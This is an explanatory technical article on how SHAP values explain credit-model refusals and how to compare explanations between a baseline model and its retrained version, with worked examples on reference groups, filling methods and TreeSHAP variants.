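# Explaining credit-model decisions with SHAP values before and after retraining

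## Credit models, retraining and the duty to explain a refusal

A credit model is a statistical model that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default. Lenders use its output to decide whom to approve and on what terms. SHAP values (short for Shapley additive explanations) divide one applicant's score among the variables used to calculate it, such as card utilization, late payments and income. Lenders use these values to check which variables drive a model. In the United States, they also use them to find the reasons they must give applicants they refuse. Lenders retrain their models from time to time, usually on newer loans, and the new version may use different variables or weigh the same ones differently. The SHAP values then change too, sometimes even for applicants whose circumstances have stayed the same.

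### From credit file to refusal

When someone applies for a credit card, the lender obtains their file from a credit bureau. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), a guide the research nonprofit drew up with a group of banks, lists the information scoring models usually take from this file: payment history, the share of available credit already in use (utilization), the age and mix of accounts, and recent applications for credit. The model uses this information to estimate the probability of default, which is the chance that the borrower will fall seriously behind within a set period. A common definition of default is a payment more than 90 days late.

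Most credit models add on another scale, the log odds. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of default $p$ divided by the probability of no default, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Log odds of $z$ correspond to a default probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so log odds of 0 correspond to 50% and log odds of 0.8 to about 69%.

An explanation in log odds has no fixed translation into percentage points, because the same step in log odds can change the probability by different amounts. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, work through a rise in default probability from 10% to 20%. At 10% there is one defaulter for every nine borrowers who repay, and at 20% there is one for every four. The odds of default are 2.25 times as high, so the log odds rise by 0.81, the natural logarithm of 2.25. Adding roughly 0.8 therefore takes one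 applicant from 10% to 20% and another from 50% to 69%.

Lenders usually rescale the log odds into a score, with higher scores meaning lower risk, and then set a cutoff. In FinRegLab's example, which uses the common 300 to 850 scale, a lender automatically approves applicants who score 700 or above, refuses those below 600 and reviews the rest more closely.

In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, Poretschkin (2026) built scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers to test which credit models count as AI under European law. Each card starts from 600 points, and every additional 20 points doubles the odds that the borrower does not default. The applicant below is invented, but the points come from one of these cards.

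| Variable | Applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization of cards and personal credit lines | 85% | −15 |
| Payments 30–59 days late, last two years | 1 | −14 |
| Payments 60–89 days late, last two years | 0 | +3 |
| Payments 90 or more days late | 0 | +6 |
| Monthly income | $4,200 | −2 |
| Mortgages and other real-estate loans | 0 | −3 |

The points sum to −25, which gives a score of 575. If the lender's cutoff is 600, the applicant falls 25 points short and the lender refuses the application. Each 20-point drop in score doubles the odds of default, so a 25-point drop multiplies them by $2^{25/20}$, or about 2.4. If an applicant exactly at the cutoff had a 10% probability of default, this one would have about 21%.

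Many lenders apply fixed rules as well as a model, such as turning down anyone with a bankruptcy in the past two years. When a lender refuses an applicant under one of these rules, the reason for the refusal is the rule rather than the model's output.

### Scorecards and boosted trees

The model in the table is a logistic scorecard, which is a logistic regression presented as a list of points. The regression adds up weighted variables to get the log odds. The developer first divides each variable into ranges and gives each range a weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of its share among non-defaulters divided by its share among defaulters. In Poretschkin's data, one payment 30–59 days late has a weight of evidence of −0.88, because borrowers with that record are about 2.4 times as common among defaulters as among the rest. The regression multiplies this weight by a coefficient. The −14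 points imply a coefficient of about 0.55, which is well below 1 because the other late-payment variables carry some of the same information.

Anyone who can read the table can find the reasons for this refusal. High utilization and a late payment lowered the score the most, and the effect of each doesn't depend on anything else in the file. But only the arithmetic is transparent. Credit variables overlap heavily, which makes the individual coefficients uncertain. FinRegLab notes that developers often choose between near-duplicates (such as the highest limit on any bank card, with or without cards on which the applicant is only an authorized user) without really knowing what risk each one captures.

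Because a scorecard simply adds up points, utilization of 85% earns the same points in a fifteen-year file without a late payment as in a two-year file with several. Gradient-boosted trees can treat that utilization differently in the two files. A decision tree sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether utilization is above 60% and, if so, whether there was a late payment in the past two years. Each end point, or leaf, holds a number. Boosting builds trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up the numbers from the leaves where the applicant lands. XGBoost, a popular open-source program for this, can build thousands of trees.

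Such a model can learn patterns that a scorecard developer would have to construct by hand. For example, a recent late payment may signal less risk on a card the borrower hardly uses than on one they use constantly. Risk may also be lower at moderate utilization than at either extreme.

The developer loses the column of points. Suppose a leaf adds 0.05 to the log odds of applicants who have both high utilization and a late payment. The model uses only the total and doesn't specify how much of the 0.05 belongs to utilization, so someone has to supply a rule for dividing it. SHAP is one such rule, and the next section gives its formula. Some lenders first tried fitting a simple linear model to the complex model's predictions and explaining the linear model instead. FinRegLab reports wide agreement that these linear models are too inaccurate for refusal notices.

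The trees also don't always predict better. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2025) compared two kinds of logistic regression with a constrained XGBoost model on one credit dataset. All three reached an AUC of 0.82 to 0.84. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter.) FinRegLab's banks generally expect a gain from machine learning, particularly where variables interact, but a lender has to show that gain on its own data.

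### Why lenders retrain, and what can differ

Developers fit a bank's credit model once, on a fixed set of past loans, and it stays the same until they release another version. A comparison therefore involves two fixed models, the baseline model used before retraining and the retrained model fitted later.

Credit models are trained on old loans, because lenders must wait to see whether a borrower defaults before they can use the loan as data. In a downturn, borrowers with the same score are less likely to repay than before. Lenders also enter new markets, and new kinds of data become available, such as the flow of money through an applicant's bank account. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011, lists changes in products, clients, data and markets as things for banks to monitor. It says banks generally consider adjusting,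 recalibrating or redeveloping a model when its performance differs greatly from expectations. The guidance is not binding and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the same guidance in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) and withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

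The population stability index is a common way to detect such changes. It compares the share of applicants in each range of a variable when the model was developed, $q_i$, with the share now, $p_i$, and sums $(p_i-q_i)\ln(p_i/q_i)$ over the ranges. Sudjianto and Burakov (2025) write that practitioners see a need to recalibrate when the index exceeds 0.10. The index is fairly crude. If the share of applicants using over 90% of their limits rose from 10% to 15%, with everyone else in a single range, it would be only 0.023. It also doesn't detect a change in how applicants' characteristics relate to default if the characteristics themselves are distributed as before.

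Several things can differ between the baseline and the retrained model:

- **Data.** The loans are usually newer, and the lender sees repayment only from people it approved. The baseline model thus helps to select the data for its own successor.
- **Variables.** Developers add some and drop others, occasionally because a supplier has changed or withdrawn a data field.
- **Settings.** These include the depth and number of the trees, or the ranges on a scorecard.
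- **Training seed.** This number fixes the random choices made during training. Boosted trees often consider only a random subset of the variables at a time, so a new seed can give a different model from identical loans. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, studied how consistent SHAP values stay from one run to the next.

Retraining commonly changes more than one of these at once, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which one changed the explanation. Retrained models may also get lighter checks. According to FinRegLab, many institutions set limits within which a refitted model can skip the full validation that a new one receives. Some lenders run a "swap set" analysis, which profiles the applicants whom one version would approve and the other refuse. This helps lenders compare decisions but reveals little about reasons, because an applicant whom both versions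 refuse is not in the swap set, even if the grounds for refusal have changed.

### Who reads an explanation

Model developers use explanations to find bugs and choose variables. If an account number or a field recorded after default ranks among the most important variables, the developer knows something is wrong with the data.

Risk reviewers work independently of the developer, and their job is to challenge the model. They want to know whether the relationships in it make economic sense, whether they can reproduce the results, and whether a complicated model is justified over a simpler one.

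A refused applicant cares about their own file. The explanation may reveal an error in it, such as a default on a student loan they never took out, or show what to change before applying again.

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, a 2025 paper, describes the interests of such readers as partly competing. In credit, for example, a model may contain separate variables for late payments in the past 30, 90, 120 and 365 days. The developer needs to see all four, but an applicant who missed one payment two weeks ago would be baffled by four reasons for refusal.

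These readers also need explanations of different scope. An individual explanation accounts for one applicant's score, while a whole-model explanation summarizes what matters across many applicants. On the card above, a past payment 90 or more days late lowers the score by 35 points, more than any other entry. But the published weights imply that only about 6% of borrowers have one, and everybody else gains 6 points, so on average the variable moves a score up or down by less than 8 points. A whole-model summary could therefore rank the variable modestly, even though it may be the main reason for refusing someone in the 6%.

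*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) treats whole-model explanations as mainly for developers, validators and regulators, and explanations of individual decisions as for customers. The division is less clean in lending, because a reviewer who looks only at the whole-model summary has not checked the reasons the lender sends to applicants it refuses.

US law requires a lender that takes adverse action, such as refusing credit on the terms requested, to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or notice of the right to obtain them. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored.

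Retraining can change the reasons for a refusal even when the model barely changes. Poretschkin made a second scorecard from the same borrowers, this time letting software choose the ranges and the variables. Its AUC is 0.852, against 0.850 for the hand-built card. The hand-built card can serve as the baseline and the second card as its retrained version. They share five of their six variables, but the second uses the ratio of debts and living costs to income instead of the number of real-estate loans. If the applicant's ratio is 45%, the new score is 579, and a lender with a cutoff of 600 refuses again. But the late payment now lowers the score by 13 points and utilization by 12, so the late payment has become the leading reason.

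The top reason switched because of how the software divided utilization into ranges. It put 85% in a group that reaches down to 50%, where the average risk is lower. At 86%, the applicant would have landed in the next group and lost 23 points, making utilization the top reason by a wide margin. Neither the applicant nor the loans had changed. A model retrained on newer loans could produce the same switch because high utilization had really become less predictive of default. The two lists of reasons would look identical, so the lender could not tell from them which had happened.

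## How SHAP values are calculated for a lending model

SHAP values divide the difference between two scores among a model's variables. For a refused applicant, this is the difference between the applicant's predicted risk and the lower predicted risk of a reference group. The difficult part is dividing the effects that boosted trees assign to combinations of variables.

SHAP uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953) for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among the players. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the rule with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is a weighted average of how much the profit rises when they join each possible group of colleagues. In a credit model, the variables replace the employees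 and the score replaces the profit. Several researchers had already applied Shapley's formula to statistical models when *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought their methods into one framework and coined the name SHAP.

### The formula

Let $N$ be the set of the model's $M$ variables and $S$ any subset of it. Write $v(S)$ for the model's output when the variables in $S$ take the applicant's values and the rest are absent. The SHAP value of variable $i$ is

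$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The square bracket holds the change in output when variable $i$ joins the variables in $S$. If the analyst reveals the applicant's variables to the model one at a time, in random order, the fraction in front of the bracket is the probability that the variables in $S$, and no others, come before $i$. A variable's SHAP value is therefore the change in output when the analyst reveals it, averaged over every possible order.

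In any single order, the changes lead step by step from the output with nothing revealed to the output with everything revealed. They sum to the whole difference, and so do their averages:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x)-v(\varnothing)$$

The SHAP values for an applicant sum to $f(x) - v(\varnothing)$, where $f(x)$ is the applicant's score and $v(\varnothing)$ is the reference score. Lundberg and Lee call this additivity property local accuracy. A variable has a negative SHAP value when it makes the applicant look safer than the reference.

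### A worked example

Take a model with three yes-or-no variables: high utilization ($u$), a late payment ($d$) and a short credit file ($a$). Its log odds of default are

$$-2.0+1.0u+0.8d+0.4a+0.6ud$$

The last term applies only to people who have both high utilization and a late payment. The applicant has all three problems, (1,1,1), which gives log odds of 0.8 and a default probability of 69%. The reference person has none of them, (0,0,0), which gives log odds of −2.0 and a default probability of 12%. The difference in log odds is 2.8. In this example, an absent variable takes the reference person's value.

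Three variables have six possible orders. The table shows how much each variable adds when its turn comes.

| Order | Utilization | Late payment | Short file |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u, d, a$ | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| $u, a, d$ | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| $a, u, d$ | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| $d, u, a$ | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| $d, a, u$ | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| $a, d, u$ | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| **Average (SHAP value)** | **1.3** | **1.1** | **0.4** |

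In the first row, revealing utilization raises the log odds from −2.0 to −1.0. Revealing the late payment raises them to 0.4, because it adds its own 0.8 and the 0.6 for the combination. Revealing the short file then raises them to 0.8. The three SHAP values sum to 2.8, as additivity requires.

The short credit file adds 0.4 in every order because it doesn't interact with anything. High utilization and the late payment add 0.6 only in combination, so SHAP credits the whole 0.6 to whichever comes later in the order. Each comes later in half of the orders, so each gets 0.3 on average. If a leaf adds 0.05 for the same combination, SHAP likewise gives each variable 0.025, provided the reference person has neither problem.

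Every row of the table also sums to 2.8, so a lender could satisfy additivity by always using the same order. But the late payment is the leading factor in three of the orders, and utilization is in the other three. Averaging over all six avoids an arbitrary choice between them. Lundberg and Lee argued that only Shapley's formula satisfies additivity and two other properties. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample in which the model is a product of three variables. Using a fixed order there meets all three conditions but gives the last variable all the credit. Excluding this result requires a separate symmetry condition, which gives equal shares to variables that play identical roles.

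### What a different reference does

We can also compare the same applicant with someone whose only problem is a late payment, (0,1,0). This person's log odds are −1.2, so the gap shrinks to 2.0. Utilization gets 1.6, the short file gets 0.4 and the late payment gets 0.

The late payment now has a SHAP value of zero because the applicant and the reference both have one, so revealing it doesn't change the model's output. The model still adds 0.8 for a late payment, and another 0.6 when it occurs with high utilization. That entire 0.6 now goes to utilization, because the late payment is present from the start. A SHAP value of zero can therefore mean that the model doesn't use a variable, or that the applicant doesn't differ from the reference on it.

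Analysts usually compare an applicant with a group. They can calculate the applicant's SHAP values against each member separately and average the results. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) justifies this procedure mathematically. If half the group has feature values (0,0,0) and half has (0,1,0), the applicant's SHAP values are as follows.

| Variable | Reference (0,0,0) | Reference (0,1,0) | Half of each |
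|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.45 |
| Late payment | 1.1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Short file | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Total gap** | **2.8** | **2.0** | **2.4** |

Explaining the applicant against a single average of the group's records is a shortcut that works only for linear models. Suppose half the group's records are (0,0,0) and half are (1,1,0). Averaging the separate explanations gives a total gap of 1.6. The average record is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which includes half a late payment, and the gap from that record is 1.75.

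Using a record of all zeros as the baseline is also a problem, because the meaning of zero depends on how the data are coded. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a variable for sex has a SHAP value of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if men are coded as 1, even though the model's predictions are identical in both cases.

The choice of reference group can also change which factor contributes most in a realistic credit file. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency and 53% utilization. When they compared this applicant with a broad sample of people who narrowly passed, the delinquency contributed most to the score gap. Revolving credit contributed most when they instead used passing applicants with more similar delinquency histories.

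### Log odds or probability

An analyst can calculate SHAP values for the log odds or the probability of default, but the two sets of values are not interchangeable. In the worked example, with (0,0,0) as the reference, the SHAP values for probability are 26.9 percentage points for utilization, 22.8 for the late payment and 7.4 for the short file. They sum to the difference between the reference probability of 12% and the applicant's 69%.

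The ranking is the same as before, although it can change with more interactions or a mixed reference group. The short file added 0.4 to the log odds in every order, but it adds between 4.9 and 9.1 percentage points to the probability, depending on which features were added before it. This is because equal steps in log odds are not equal steps in probability. Explaining probabilities therefore creates interactions that aren't in the model's arithmetic, which is a good reason to prefer log odds for most credit models.

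The reference score also depends on whether the average is taken in log odds or in probabilities. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of two equally likely outcomes with log odds of 0 and 4. Averaging the log odds gives 2, while averaging the probabilities and converting the result back gives log odds of 1.05. Two analysts using the same applicant, model and reference group could therefore calculate different gaps between the applicant's score and the reference score.

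### Filling in absent variables

A model needs a value for every input, so "absent" has to mean something specific. There are three common meanings:

- One reference record supplies the missing values, as in the worked example.
- Independent filling draws the missing values from the reference group without regard to the applicant's known values. Averaging over single references does exactly this. The literature's names for it are "interventional" and "marginal".
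- Conditional filling draws the missing values from people who resemble the applicant on the variables already revealed. If the applicant has high utilization, for example, the absent balance comes from people with high utilization.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional filling, then used independent filling as an approximation because the conditional version is hard to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that independent filling is the right definition. In their example, two variables always have the same value, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model's output is the first variable. The average output is 0.5. For someone with a 1 on both, the output is 1, which leaves 0.5 to explain. Under conditional filling, learning the second variable reveals the first, so the expected output rises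 to 1 even though the model doesn't use the second variable. Each variable therefore gets 0.25. Independent filling gives 0.5 to the first variable and 0 to the second.

A lender using conditional filling could therefore tell an applicant that the refusal was based on a variable the model doesn't use. Conditional filling also works poorly when data are sparse. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a person whose exact value on each variable appears nowhere else in the training records. Once any one variable is known, the only matching record is the person's own. The first variable is therefore credited with the whole difference between the person's prediction and the average, and averaging over all orderings gives every variable an equal share, regardless of the model. Analysts can avoid this by matching on similar values instead of identical ones, but the results then depend on how close a match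 they require.

Independent filling has a different drawback, since it produces records that no real person could have. It may combine the applicant's 95% utilization with somebody else's zero balance. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a trade-off between conditional filling, which requires another model of how the variables relate, and independent filling, which tests the credit model on inputs unlike its training data. Sudjianto and Burakov reduce the problem with independent filling by replacing balance, limit and utilization together as one block.

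Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the right choice between the two kinds of SHAP value depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's variables by both kinds. They then replaced as many as ten variables with their averages, one at a time in ranked order, and measured the change in the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell far more when the ranking came from independent filling.

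The setup favored that result. In a linear model with coefficient $\beta_i$ and average value $\mu_i$, independent filling gives variable $i$ a SHAP value of $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, which is how much the log odds fall when the variable moves to its average. Still, the test shows how far a conditional ranking can be from what the model responds to. In the same paper, conditional filling did better at finding the 40 genes out of 1,000 that drove a simulated drug response. There the researchers wanted to learn about biology and didn't care which of several related genes one particular model had picked. But a lender explaining a refusal has to account for its own model, and independent filling suits that better.

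### TreeSHAP

The formula requires the model's output for every subset of the variables. With 50 variables, that is about a million billion subsets for each applicant. Methods that work on any type of model use sampling instead, which leaves some random error in the values. For tree models, *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) presents TreeSHAP, which computes the values exactly without evaluating every subset.

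TreeSHAP goes through each tree once, tracking the proportion of variable subsets of each size that would reach each branch. At each leaf, it uses these proportions to give each variable on the path its correctly weighted share. It can then add the results across trees because the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and a depth of $D$, computation time grows in proportion to $TLD^2$, compared with $TL2^M$ for the direct calculation with $M$ variables. The 2018 paper reports that explaining a prediction from an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 variables takes 0.08 seconds.

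Before TreeSHAP, analysts could use a shortcut devised by Ando Saabas, which follows the applicant down the tree and credits the feature at each split with the change in the expected output. This considers the features in only one order, the order in which the tree splits. The 2018 paper shows the consequence with a toy model of disease risk. The risk is 80 for people with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, and the average is 20. The tree splits on fever first, so for someone with both symptoms, Saabas's method gives fever 20 and cough 40, while Shapley's formula gives each 30. A second model adds 10 points for anyone with a cough, and its tree splits on cough first. Cough now matters more, but Saabas's method lowers its credit from 40 to 25, while Shapley's formula raises it from 30 to 35.

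Consistency is the guarantee that a variable's share will not fall if its contribution rises or stays the same in every subset. Without it, a lender who retrains a model can't tell whether a smaller share means that the new model relies less on the variable.

TreeSHAP has two versions, which fill in absent variables differently. At a split on an absent variable, the path-dependent version follows both branches and weights each by the share of training records that took it, which is stored in the tree. The interventional version fills in absent variables from a supplied set of reference records, independently of the variables that are present. For each reference record, it follows one branch at splits where the applicant and the reference record go the same way, and both branches where they go different ways. Its running time is proportional to the number of reference records. Lundberg, Erion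 and colleagues (2019) call this version Independent Tree SHAP in *Explainable AI for Trees* and used 200 reference records in their experiments.

A small example shows how much the version can matter. Suppose a tree adds 0.6 to the log odds of people with both high utilization and a late payment, and nothing to anyone else's. Among 100 training records, 40 have high utilization, 26 have a late payment and 20 have both. The tree could test utilization first and then check the 40 for late payments, or test late payments first and then check the 26 for high utilization. Both trees give everyone the same score. For an applicant with both problems, the SHAP values are as follows.

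| Version of TreeSHAP | Utilization | Late payment |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree splits on utilization first | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on late payment first | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Interventional, either tree, all 100 records as reference | 0.20 | 0.28 |

In the first row, when utilization comes up first, late payment is absent and the tree fills it in from the 40 people with high utilization, half of whom have paid late. The interventional version fills it in from all 100 people, 26% of whom have paid late. The path-dependent values also differ from those that conditional filling would give, which are 0.16 and 0.32. Scott Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi by email that the path-dependent method assumes "the distribution generated by the tree".

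Lenders have a strong reason to use the interventional version when comparing models. Retraining often rearranges a model's trees, and path-dependent values can change for that reason alone, even if every applicant's score stays the same. The path-dependent version also takes its reference group from the loans used to train the model, so retraining on newer loans changes the reference group. With the interventional version, the analyst chooses the reference group and can keep it after retraining. The interventional version can also explain probabilities, using an approximation that needs individual reference records. However, it takes longer to run, and it creates unrealistic records because it fills in features independently of the applicant's other features.

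Analysts can use the wrong version by accident. According to *SHAP in Practice*, a chapter of an online textbook on credit modeling, the shap library uses the interventional version if the analyst supplies a background dataset and otherwise uses the trees' own training counts. To make the values reproducible, the analyst should keep the actual reference records and note the output scale, the filling method, and the software version and settings. The chapter also advises keeping the same reference across model versions, because changing it changes every earlier value.

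### Baseline Shapley for refusals

Sundararajan and Najmi use the name Baseline Shapley for the method with a single reference record. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo adapted it to explain refusals. They compare the refused applicant $x^D$ with a record $x^A$ that the lender would accept, and divide the difference in log odds, $f(x^D)-f(x^A)$, among the variables. The worked example uses Baseline Shapley with (0,0,0) as the reference. Interventional TreeSHAP computes the same values when its reference group has one member.

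The method works for any model and requires no estimate of how the variables relate. The analyst only has to run the model on mixtures of the two records, $2^M$ of them for $M$ variables. Nair and colleagues consider this practical for up to about 20 variables, which means roughly a million runs per applicant. Models with only pairwise interactions need far fewer. If a model contains the term $b\,x_1x_2$, the first variable's share of it is

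$$b\,(x_1^D-x_1^A)\,\frac{x_2^D+x_2^A}{2}$$

In the worked example this gives utilization $0.6\times1\times\frac{1+0}{2}=0.3$ against the reference without a late payment and $0.6\times1\times\frac{1+1}{2}=0.6$ against the one with it.

Nair and colleagues tested the method on simulated credit card data with 50,000 customers and ten variables, using a neural network as the credit model. The lender refused anyone whose default probability exceeded 25%. The researchers built the reference record from the 75th percentile of each variable, and its default probability was 1.6%. One refused applicant had a default probability of 29.4%, which is 3.24 higher in log odds than the reference record. The applicant's short credit history accounted for 1.93 of that difference and recent credit inquiries for 1.01. The three late-payment variables contributed exactly zero because neither record showed a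 late payment.

The cutoff of 25% corresponds to log odds of −1.10, and the applicant's were −0.88, so only 0.22 of that gap lies between the applicant and the cutoff. The other 3.02 lies between the cutoff and a very safe reference record, and has little to do with the refusal. The explanation correctly describes how the applicant differs from that record, but the variables could rank differently against a reference closer to the cutoff.

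### From individual values to a ranking

To summarize a whole model, analysts calculate SHAP values for many applicants and average their sizes, ignoring the sign. The importance of variable $i$ over $n$ applicants is

$$I_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_i^{(k)}\bigr|$$

where $\phi_i^{(k)}$ is the variable's SHAP value for applicant $k$. Sorting the variables by importance gives the ranking.

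Other measures are also called importance. XGBoost can report "gain", which adds up how much each variable's splits reduced the model's error in training. The 2018 TreeSHAP paper shows that gain can fall when a model comes to rely more on a variable, a defect it shares with Saabas's method. Permutation importance measures how much less accurate the predictions become when a variable's values are shuffled. SHAP importance instead measures how far a variable moves the score, whether or not that improves the prediction. A ranking by one measure therefore can't serve as a baseline for a ranking by another.

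Averaging absolute SHAP values hides how a variable's effects differ between applicants. For example, the number of credit inquiries might raise every applicant's log odds by 0.3, while income raises them by 0.3 for half the applicants and lowers them by 0.3 for the other half. A recent default might raise them by 3.0 for one applicant in ten and have no effect on the rest. All three variables would have an importance of 0.3, even though the default multiplies the odds by about 20 for the applicants it affects.

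A SHAP summary plot shows the individual values. Each variable has a row with one dot per person, placed according to the SHAP value and colored by the value of the variable. Lundberg and colleagues drew one in their 2018 paper for a model of mortality in 9,932 people. Age was the most important variable. Blood pressure had a large effect for only a minority, who appeared as a long tail of dots on the high-risk side.

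The individual values still combine a variable's own effect with its share of any interactions. SHAP interaction values, from the same paper, separate the two. In the worked example, they split utilization's 1.3 into its own effect of 1.0 and an interaction share of 0.3, and the late payment's 1.1 into 0.8 and 0.3. This shows an analyst that the model treats the combination as worse than the two separate effects added together.

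Importance also depends on which applicants are averaged and on the reference group. Suppose the model from the worked example scores 100 applicants with low utilization, ten of whom have a late payment. With (0,0,0) as the reference, the late-payment feature has a SHAP value of 0.8 for those ten and 0 for the others, so its importance is 0.08. With (0,1,0) as the reference, its SHAP value is 0 for the ten and −0.8 for the other 90, so its importance is 0.72. In a report on a retrained model, this ninefold rise would look like a major change in how the model works, even though only the reference changed.

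## Comparing a baseline model with its retrained version

A comparison of SHAP values shows the effect of retraining only if nothing differs except the model. The analyst works in this order:

1. Freeze both models, along with the code that prepares their inputs.
2. Choose one set of applicants and score all of them with both models.
3. Calculate both sets of SHAP values with the same reference group, output scale, version of TreeSHAP and software release.
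4. Align the variables, giving zero to any variable that a model lacks.
5. Compare the whole models: how many variables they use, how they rank them and how large the effects are.
6. Compare the explanations of individual applicants.

### What goes wrong when the conditions differ

A simple test of the set-up is to compare the baseline model with a copy of itself, which should give differences of zero. The table shows the nonzero differences that can appear when one condition is not met. Its illustrative numbers come from the small invented models in the previous section.

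| What differs | Apparent change in an identical model |
|---|---|
| Applicants: 10 in 100 have a late payment, then 30 in 100 (all with low utilization) | Importance of late payment rises from 0.08 to 0.24 |
| Reference: no problems, then one late payment | Late payment's SHAP value falls from 1.1 to 0 |
| Scale: log odds, then probability | Utilization's SHAP value falls from 1.3 to 0.27 |
| TreeSHAP: path-dependent, then interventional | Utilization falls from 0.27 to 0.20, late payment rises from 0.21 to 0.28, and the leading variable switches |

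Freezing a model means saving the fitted trees together with the rules for filling in missing entries and grouping categories. The analyst can check the copy by reproducing a few scores from the lender's records. Recalculating the baseline's SHAP values is safer than taking them from an old report, because the SHAP software changes too. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list two such changes. Version 0.47.1 corrected wrong values for tree models with missing data, and version 0.52.0 changed how the GPU version of TreeSHAP handles missing entries in XGBoost models. Many credit files have missing entries, so old and new values could differ because of the software alone.

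The baseline model's explanations can't replace the retrained model's. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, tested this on models that detect card fraud, using an explanation method other than SHAP. Replacing the original model's five most important variables with typical values moved a retrained model's score only 72% to 77% as far as replacing the retrained model's own top five.

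The comparison should use applicants whose loans neither model was trained on. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) warns that using training data inflates the SHAP values of variables the model has memorized. If the comparison uses recent borrowers whose loans were in the retrained model's training data but not the baseline's, this inflation affects only the retrained model's SHAP values.

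Scoring the same people with both models also avoids differences between samples. Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, explained a fraud model month by month on samples of synthetic card transactions. Wu measured how much the variables' shares of total importance moved between months, on a scale where 0 means no movement. The average movement was 0.017 with samples of 1,000 transactions and 0.009 with samples of 5,000. Much of the movement in the smaller samples therefore came from drawing different transactions.

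The analyst needs to use the same reference records for both models, because a new sample from the same population can change the explanation. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained a neural network's predictions on a public credit dataset five times, each time with a new random sample of 100 reference records. The model and the applicants stayed the same, yet the leading variable differed in 43% of the comparisons between runs. Some of this variation may come from randomness in their approximation method. On a smaller dataset of German loans, the most common leading variable ranked first about 96% of the time, so the size of the problem depends on the model and the data.

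*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that larger reference groups give steadier individual values and rankings. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) note in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* that the average squared error typically falls in inverse proportion to group size. Going from 100 to 1,000 records therefore cuts the typical error by about two thirds, but the calculation takes ten times as long. The software may also use fewer records than the analyst supplies. According to the SHAP library's documentation, its Independent masker, which holds the reference records, keeps at most 100 unless the analyst raises the limit.

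Hwang and colleagues got much more consistent SHAP values from run to run when they used clustering to condense a large reference group into typical records. For a decision tree, however, the top three variables differed from those for the full group by more than the researchers' threshold in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random samples.

As in the previous section's example, path-dependent TreeSHAP can explain two equivalent models differently. Filom and colleagues, then at the card lender Discover, constructed two equivalent trees that a training program would be about equally likely to produce. The leading variable differed between the two explanations for at least 27% of the data. The library's version of TreeSHAP depends on whether the analyst supplies reference records, so an analyst who forgets them for one of the models will mix the versions.

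The default scale of SHAP values depends on the type of model. According to the documentation for SHAP's TreeExplainer, XGBoost models produce log odds by default, while scikit-learn random forests produce probabilities. A lender that replaces a random forest with XGBoost will therefore compare SHAP values on different scales unless the analyst sets a common one. Rescaling the values afterward doesn't solve this. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows that changing the output, such as from log odds to probability, can reverse the sign of a variable's SHAP value.

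The library can also check that the SHAP values and the reference score add up to the model's output. This catches some errors, but the values add up for any reference group, so the check can't confirm that both models were compared against the same group.

### Aligning the variables

Retraining often adds and drops variables, so the two lists of SHAP values may not match. The analyst should list every variable that appears in either model and enter a SHAP value of zero for any variable a model lacks. Comparing only the shared variables leaves out the additions and removals, which may be the largest changes.

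Shapley's formula also gives an unused variable a value of zero, because revealing that variable never changes the output. Game theorists call this the null-player property. It holds for both versions of TreeSHAP but not for conditional filling. A variable with a value of zero may still be related to default, since the model may get the same information from another variable.

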